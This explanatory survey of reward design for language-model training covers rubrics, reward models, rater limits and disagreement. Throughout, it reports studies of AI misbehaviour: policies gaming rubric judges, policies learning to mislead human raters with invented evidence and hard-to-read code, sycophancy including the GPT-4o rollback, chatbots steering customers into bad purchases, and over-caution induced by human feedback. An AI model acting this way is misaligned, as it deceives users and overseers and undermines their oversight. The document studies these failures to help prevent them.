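Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists and reward models most directly. They sampled two answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had different scorers pick the better one, and trained the policy by DPO on the pairs with the largest differences. The two reward models were Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. Both rank well on RewardBench, which measures how often a scorer picks the better of two answers.

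| Scorer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test whether answers obey explicit constraints, and the last two measure win rates on general requests. The IFEval figures are strict prompt-level scores, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. The checklist was the only scorer that never made the policy worse. Its clearest win was on FollowBench, where it beat Skywork by 5.8 points and ArmoRM by 4.9. But Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and 4.4 points better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title overstates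 the result. Checklists worked better than a good reward model for requests that spell out what the user wants, but not for ordinary conversation, where the reward model was better.

The judge had 72 billion parameters, far more than either reward model, but the checklist must account for much of the result, because the same judge without one made the policy worse on all five benchmarks. A more serious limitation is that the scorers only labelled a fixed set of answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well each would work as the reward in a long reinforcement learning run.

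Checklists also take a lot of compute. Grading answers to 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half but gave somewhat worse results on the harder constraints.

The checklists did badly on RewardBench's safety questions, picking the better answer 71.4% of the time, against 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. This is probably because a checklist drawn from a harmful request mostly describes how to fulfil it. Criteria for refusals have to come from the developer's policy instead.

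### Adding rules to a reward model

OpenAI tried writing the standard down as rules in 2024. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes what can go wrong when raters have to guess the policy. In one experiment, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting this in a reward model requires new labels, whereas a written rule can mostly be corrected by editing it.

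Under their policy, some requests called for a short apology and a refusal, some for a gentler refusal that acknowledged the user's feelings, and the rest for a normal answer. The team broke each kind of response into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a linear formula combined the probabilities into a score. To fit the formula's weights, the team generated answers whose correct ranking followed from the policy. They then added this score to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

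The method used human labels for only 518 answers, which the researchers marked themselves to tune the grader's instructions. The grader's average accuracy rose from 43.8% with the smallest model to 93.6% with the largest. On a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for training on human safety preferences. Using the helpfulness reward model alone scored 95.8, so much of the gap arose because human feedback had made the policy too cautious.

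A developer who already has preference data can extract rules from it. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) gave a reasoning model 256 pairs of answers, asked it to explain why the preferred one was better, and merged the explanations into a short list of rules. A small language model checked each answer against the rules. They rescaled the share of rules satisfied to match the reward model's range and added it to the reward model's score.

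The resulting policy won 21.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after correction for length, against 16.8% for the best policy trained on the reward model without rules. During a second pass through the training data, two of the three baselines began to worsen on held-out prompts, while AutoRule held steady. The extracted rules don't account for all of the gain, however, because the method also told the checker to pass only concise answers. Without that instruction and the rescaling, the win rate fell to 14.5%.

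Both of these methods kept the reward model. They are evidence for adding rules to a reward model and say little about replacing one.

### Rubrics written by language models

Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand is slow, so most large datasets use rubrics written by a language model. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost by using them. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. The researchers then measured how often various judges picked the answer that people preferred.

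| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven judges tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Three conventional reward models scored between 47% and 50%, about the same as guessing. These scores are low because the pairs are hard, and they do not measure accuracy on ordinary prompts.

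The models' rubrics failed because they left out important criteria. Depending on the method, they included between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of their own criteria matched nothing on the experts' lists. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked for the rate. On safety prompts, judges using model-written rubrics were right less than 40% of the time, compared with about 90% or more using human ones.

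Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with a full rubric it generated itself and 75.4% with two human criteria per prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Policies trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench when the model writing the rubrics had a reference answer and 32.0% when it did not. Policies trained on human rubrics scored 34.8%. This fits with RubricBench if the hard part of writing a rubric is deciding what a good answer needs, since a reference answer already contains most of that decision. Experts may therefore do more good by writing good answers than by editing criteria, at least in subjects where a good answer can be written.

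Even with human rubrics, few judges scored much above 85%. One judge noticed that both answers had failed a mandatory requirement, then chose between them by counting the other items. It is safer to enforce mandatory requirements in the code that combines the verdicts, for example by setting the reward to zero when an answer fails one.

### When the policy exploits the judge

All of these accuracy figures come from answers that nobody had optimised against the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Scale AI published in May 2026, shows what happens when training begins. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with model-written rubrics. For each subject, they ran training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus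 4.6, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 26, the rate is 65%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

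| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress did not meet the panel's standards. The judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The rate also climbed by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

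The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of failure:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer had only implied or left unsupported.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. Splitting compound criteria and stating exactly what counts as a mention should therefore help with either judge. Under this study's marking instructions, an answer could satisfy a criterion containing "such as" or "including" by giving just one of the listed examples, so a developer who wants all of them has to say so.

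The panel consists of language models, so its verdicts can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers, its unanimous rejections scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. The strong training judge did about as well, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The study also had only one run for each combination of judge and subject.

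### Knowing when to stop

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. The gap is the average log probability per token that the policy gives those answers without the rubric, minus the average with it. If the average is −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.30. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

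With the weak judge, the gap narrowed until about the middle of training and then stalled or widened. In all four runs, the gap's best point came within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that training with the weak judge had gone on too long. The gap is an easy way to decide when to stop training, but it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot be used to detect what the rubric is missing.

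The same experiment suggests putting the rubric in the prompt as an alternative to training. Given the rubric this way, the untrained policy scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science by the panel's marking, higher than any trained version scored without it. This won't work with rubrics that differ for every question, because a real user's question arrives without one. But a return policy applies to every customer, so the shop should try putting its rules in the assistant's instructions before it trains anything.

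### When the policy exploits the rubric

A better judge cannot fix a rubric that leaves things out. Three panel models compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

The marks for individual qualities explain the reversal. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall mark fell by 1.02, and its answers became 2.8 times as long.

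Most of the rubrics' weight rewarded this. Criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about accuracy or things to avoid carried 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. An expert can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could be wrong or long-winded. Even the negative criterion in the bicarbonate example penalises a missing warning, so a policy can satisfy it by adding a sentence.

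This evidence has weaknesses. No people compared the answers, and the judges working without the rubric were still told to score conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, which would favour shorter answers. The link between the rubrics' balance and the drop in quality is a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain with a different balance. Still, the factual errors are hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

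The result also casts some doubt on gains measured with rubrics. The policy's HealthBench score improved in the same medical run, but 76.1% of HealthBench's own weight is on things an answer should contain. Gunjal and colleagues reported a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over a judge that scored answers without a rubric, and part of that gain could have the same cause. Their gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test is smaller but does not have this problem. They did not compare rubrics with a trained reward model on either test.

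Researchers have started to look for remedies. Viswanathan and colleagues found early on that their policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, stay on topic and use a suitable tone. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, which can make it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them but doesn't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

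### Choosing between a rubric and a reward model

A rubric is a better choice than a reward model when the standard exists independently of the answers being judged, as with a refusal policy, a list of user instructions or a clinical guideline. People can then name the likely mistakes in advance, whereas a reward model would have to learn from thousands of comparisons what someone could write on a page. A rubric is also easier to update when the policy changes. But it needs a strong judge, and an expert has to supply either the criteria or good reference answers.

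The case for rubrics is weaker when quality depends on things that are hard to list, such as judgment about what to leave out. A rubric for general advice or conversation will mostly reward coverage, so the policy will learn to cover more. A reward model can learn a preference for shorter or more accurate answers that nobody has specified, though it can learn unwanted preferences in the same way. For tasks that involve some rules and a lot of taste, adding rule scores to a reward model is better supported than using a rubric alone.

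A developer can test a rubric before training on it. For each of 100 prompts, the developer scores 16 answers with the rubric, then asks people who haven't seen the rubric to compare the top-scoring answer with one chosen at random from the same 16. If they prefer the top-scoring answer on about 75 prompts, the rubric measures something they value. If they prefer it on about 50, the rubric is doing no better than chance, and the developer can look for missing criteria in the comparisons where the top-scoring answer lost. The test depends on people being able to spot a false claim in a long, confident answer.

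## Finding out whether people can judge the outputs

A reward model can only learn to recognise quality if its raters can see what makes one answer better than another. When they can't, they choose on other grounds, the reward model learns to predict those choices, and training produces answers that look good to raters.

As with a verifier, random mistakes usually do less harm than systematic ones. If raters prefer a wrong answer to the right one 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores the wrong answer 0.41 higher, and more comparisons of the same kind only make that estimate more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which quality control based on agreement between raters won't remove.

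Raters' approval differs from the quality of an output for four main reasons: they lack the expertise the task needs, the output is too long to inspect, its consequences come later, or it flatters or persuades them.

### Tasks that need expertise

In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater preferred that answer. The rater was right, but someone who knew nothing about South Africa would probably have made the same choice, because the Ramaphosa answer is longer and sounds more careful. If the two names had been swapped, that person would have picked the wrong answer.

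Raters like this teach a reward model to reward length and caution, and nobody will notice as long as the careful-sounding answer is usually correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which training exploits easily learned cues, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, because they consistently won approval.

Raters with partial knowledge can judge outputs worse than raters with none. In the earlier question about sodium bicarbonate, a rater who knew only the standard formula would confidently prefer the riskier dose.

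### Outputs too long to inspect

Skilled raters can also fail if they don't have time to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a 7-billion-parameter policy answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy of the same size wrote a Python program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the policy had produced an output before or after reinforcement learning.

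For the questions, the team trained the policy once against a reward model fitted to human judgments of this task, and once against a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest unit tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

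| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two unit tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-way choice, which is worse than chance. Raters still made an effort after training, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

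The trained policy invented more convincing evidence, picked passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on testing, and some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote.

Giving people more time to judge may not be enough. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from people with no time limit, and the policy trained on it still misled the timed raters about as much as the other policy did. Better labels did help. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the policy became more accurate and misled raters far less often. The policies were small and the study covered only two tasks, so the exact rates won't carry over to other projects. The programming run had no learned reward model, so it shows only that people's usual checks can be exploited.

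### Consequences that come later

A rater who scores shopping advice at the end of a conversation has to guess whether the purchase will work out, and the advice influences that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing the rater the outcome first. In their main test, a chatbot could see the features of three products, but a simulated customer could not. After the customer had decided, a larger language model simulated the outcome, such as whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The simulated customer said which of two conversations was better only after seeing the outcome. The simulation did not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating.

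The researchers measured success by the customer's true utility, which was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 gets 0.8. When the researchers trained a policy on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero.

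All of that feedback came from a language model, so the researchers also had 200 people try two of the trained chatbots and rate them on a five-point scale before and after learning the outcome.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

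Before they learned the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally. Collecting more ratings at that point would not have shown a developer that one chatbot was leading people into bad purchases.

However, the setting suited the method, because a table of product features showed whether each purchase met the customer's requirement. Simulating what happens to someone who follows career advice would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

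### Answers that flatter the rater

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or praising them when they don't deserve it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on its effects. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where the consensus was that they were in the wrong, then read a response that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. Those responses also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Willingness to repair it fell by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with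 2,405 people and again finds that sycophancy made them less willing to make amends.

These participants judged advice about themselves, real or imagined. The preference for agreement looks weaker in the datasets that developers train on. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test examples. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

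| Dataset | Agreed more | Equal | Agreed less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so raters had good reason to like it. This counts against the idea that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer it. However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that people who rate answers to their own prompts are more biased towards agreement, because they share any misconception in the prompt. The large figure of 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture, but it is only weak evidence because the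 datasets differ in many other ways.

Even a modest preference among raters for answers that agree with a false belief can do damage, because optimisation amplifies it. Suppose the policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which gives that answer a reward lead of 0.41. Under the earlier rule of multiplying each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, the best policy agrees 27% of the time when β is 1 and 56% of the time when β is 0.25.

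For each of many prompts containing a false belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy on most prompts while increasing it on a large minority, and an average over all prompts would hide the increase.

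### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

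On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gave more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements, so its posts don't establish how much the thumbs data contributed.

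Most of the checks missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

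The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the test measured success by the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A developer who suspects that raters can't see a flaw needs at least one check that doesn't depend on their approval. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

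### Running a pilot with seeded errors

Before paying for a full round of labelling, a developer can plant errors in good answers and count how often the flawed versions win.

1. Collect 100 real prompts, each with an answer that an expert has confirmed.
2. Copy each answer and put in one error serious enough that the expert would reject it. Keep the length, tone and layout the same, and include errors of every kind that the task might produce.
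3. Mix these pairs with ordinary ones in random order, so that raters don't start hunting for errors.
4. Give them to the people who would do the real labelling, with the same instructions, pay and time limits.
5. Count how often the flawed answer wins for each kind of error, treating a tie as half a win.

Suppose a company building a shopping assistant has one rater judge each pair of answers and gets the results below. If the flawed answer wins a share *w* of the comparisons, a reward model that fits those choices exactly scores the correct answer $\ln\frac{1-w}{w}$ higher than the flawed one.

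| Seeded error | Pairs | Flawed answer wins | Correct answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong technical fact | 25 | 4 (16%) | 1.66 |
| Mistake deep in a long comparison | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0.58 |
| Product that won't do what the customer needs | 25 | 14 (56%) | −0.24 |
| Agreement with the customer's mistaken belief | 25 | 5 (20%) | 1.39 |

The flawed answer wins 32 times out of 100 (95% confidence interval about 24% to 42%). The breakdown matters more than the total, because a reward model trained on these raters would slightly favour recommending the wrong product. There are only 25 pairs with that error, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 73%, but even 37% would be bad. In long comparisons the correct answer leads by only 0.58, so a flawed answer with better formatting could easily overtake it.

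Any cut-off is a judgment call that depends on how much harm an error would do. In this case, the company could reasonably collect ordinary ratings for technical facts and mistaken beliefs, look for a way to improve ratings of long comparisons, and stop asking raters to judge recommendations while the outcome of the purchase is still unknown.

A pilot with obvious errors will overestimate how well raters can judge, because training favours the errors that raters miss. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after reinforcement learning. Those raters judged single outputs rather than pairs, but a similar rise here would take the share of pairs in which raters prefer the flawed answer from 32% to about half. A second round is therefore worthwhile, with a language model rewriting each flawed answer to be as convincing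 as possible. If raters then prefer the flawed answer in most pairs, they can judge the policy's current outputs but not the ones that training might produce.

The pilot is cheap. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each judgment of an answer and $1 to $9 for each judgment of a program. If we double the top rates because each comparison involves reading two outputs, 100 comparisons would cost up to $600 for answers or $1,800 for programs. The expert who prepares the pairs will probably cost more. At 15 minutes per pair and $100 an hour, that work would cost $2,500.

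### Remedies and what they cost

Experts may catch technical errors that ordinary raters miss, but 10,000 comparisons would cost $250,000 from experts and up to $60,000 from ordinary raters, based on the figures above. It therefore makes sense to give experts only the kinds of prompt on which ordinary raters failed. The experts should take the pilot too, since Wen and colleagues' students had relevant training and still misjudged 31.3% of the programs before any reinforcement learning. Competent experts may also disagree with one another, which is a separate problem.

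A cheaper option is to help the raters. A language model can list possible mistakes in each answer, write test cases, break the task into smaller parts, or debate another model while the rater listens. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work on such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, so a developer should run the pilot with and without the help to measure its benefit. If critiques cut the flawed answer's win rate in long comparisons from 36% to 10%, the correct answer's lead rises from 0.58 to 2.20. The critiques require two short generations and some extra reading.

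The critic has to comment on both answers, because a critique of only the flawed one would reveal which one is flawed. The developer should also count how often the critic reports errors in correct answers, since a confident false alarm can also mislead a rater.

The best evidence about delayed consequences is a record of what happened, such as whether the customer returned the product. But real outcomes take time to collect and depend on many things besides the advice. The developer can simulate outcomes immediately with a few extra model calls per conversation, but the simulation needs a source of facts that the policy cannot influence. The developer can check the simulation against a few hundred past cases before training on it.

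Flattery has several partial remedies. The simplest is to have someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers, although the benefit is still a conjecture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether a dataset rewards agreement when the user should be corrected, and reweighting it if so. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty to subtract whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example where raters preferred agreement 60% of the time, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the policy's agreement at 20%. They haven't tested the penalty in training, and it requires a detector to identify answers that agree with a user who is wrong. The policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

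Replacing the raters with a prompted judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small policy with judges prompted either to emphasise or to suppress these values. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the judges that emphasised them. The effect is modest, and the values were chosen to produce it, but many developers would put the same values in a judge's instructions.

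### When no remedy is enough

Sometimes the pilot fails even with experts and critiques, and the outcomes come too late to use. For example, a policy may write 200-page reports on companies that an investor is considering buying. Having an expert check a whole report costs too much, the investment may take years to succeed or fail, and a critic built on a similar model may miss the same errors. A developer in this position should not train a reward model on people's judgments of whole reports, however many judgments the budget allows.

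Looking inside the policy for signs of error is not yet a reliable substitute. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the policy that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people.

The developer can instead change the task so that people or programs can check parts of it. If the model has to quote a source for every claim in the report, a program can confirm that each quotation exists, which would catch some of the invented evidence that fooled Wen and colleagues' raters. A rater can then judge whether one passage supports one claim, and the developer can rerun the pilot on that smaller question.

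But a report can pass all these checks and still recommend a bad investment. If nobody can judge the recommendation, the developer has no reward worth optimising for it. It is better to leave the recommendation out of reinforcement learning, train on expert-written examples, and have a qualified person do their own analysis before anyone invests.

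## Finding out whether people agree enough for one score

Raters can catch every planted error and still disagree about ordinary answers, because people who judge equally well may want different things. One customer may want a two-line reply while another wants the reasons. A reward model gives each answer a single score, which has to favour one preference or compromise between them. Collecting more labels helps if raters disagree because they were tired or rushed, since it will show which answer they would choose with more care, but if they want different things, it will only measure the split more precisely.

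### Noise and the accuracy ceiling

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs, which is close to the 72.6% for InstructGPT's training raters. Suppose also that every pair has a true label, and that each rater independently reports it with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives *p* = 0.84. Even a reward model that always predicted the true label would match a single rater's choices only 84% of the time. A developer whose model scores 80% on such a test has little left to gain from a larger network. Labelling each test pair several times raises the ceiling, because the majority of three raters would match the true label 93% of the time and the majority of five 97%.

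All of this assumes that disagreement is error. Raters would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. No model could predict a rater's choice on an evenly split pair more than half the time, so the ceiling on its overall accuracy would be 73%, and adding raters would not raise it. Other mixtures put the ceiling between 73% and 84%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their training raters' choices 72.4% of the time, so their room for improvement might have been anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points.

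A pilot with five raters per pair helps to tell these cases apart.

| How the five raters split | If all disagreement is error | If 54% of pairs divide people evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 42% of pairs | 49% of pairs |
| 4–1 | 40% | 17% |
| 3–2 | 18% | 34% |

But the middle column would look the same if, on every pair, 84% of people really preferred one answer and 16% the other. To rule this out, the developer can show raters some of the pairs again two weeks later, with the answers in reverse order. If all disagreement is error, raters will contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, 27% of the time. If they contradict themselves only 10% of the time, random error explains part of the disagreement, but their settled preferences must still differ on about 21% of pairs.

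A changed choice is not always a mistake, though. As Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), preferences can be incomplete, and they shift as people learn, reflect and move between situations. Someone may find one message of condolence kinder and another more honest, and have no settled way to weigh kindness against honesty. If they are forced to choose, their answer records a preference they don't have. Raters should therefore be able to answer "I can't choose", and the developer should ask raters who change their minds for a reason.

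### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual raters' labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Developers usually see these labels only in combined form. Four raters compared each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five scored the answers in HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters favoured opposite answers, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000 were divided. Some raters strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's.

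Three of the researchers then read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
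| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The samples are small, and the researchers were inferring other people's reasons. Without repeat judgments, they also could not tell how many raters would have made the same choices again. Still, most of these causes are matters on which reasonable people differ, and errors in the answers explain only a minority of cases.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models score two answers about as far apart when raters are divided as when they agree, although in theory an even split should produce nearly equal scores. Using the gap between scores to pick out divided pairs worked slightly worse than guessing, even when the researchers trained the models on every rater's label instead of the majority vote. A developer therefore can't find the disagreement afterwards by looking for small gaps, and should keep the individual labels.

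### What one score does to a minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the instructions given to the rater. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model learns that preference, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grants to the students who need them.

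For example, suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer answer B by 4 units. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the starting policy gives the two answers equally often, training with β = 0.25 produces a policy that gives A about five times in six.

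More comparisons would not help, because they would look identical if the 60% cared strongly and the 40% mildly, and A would then be ahead on average by 2.0. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from data like this. They also show that a reward model does rank answers by average utility if the differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every answer. The risk comes from answers that matter far more to some people than to others.

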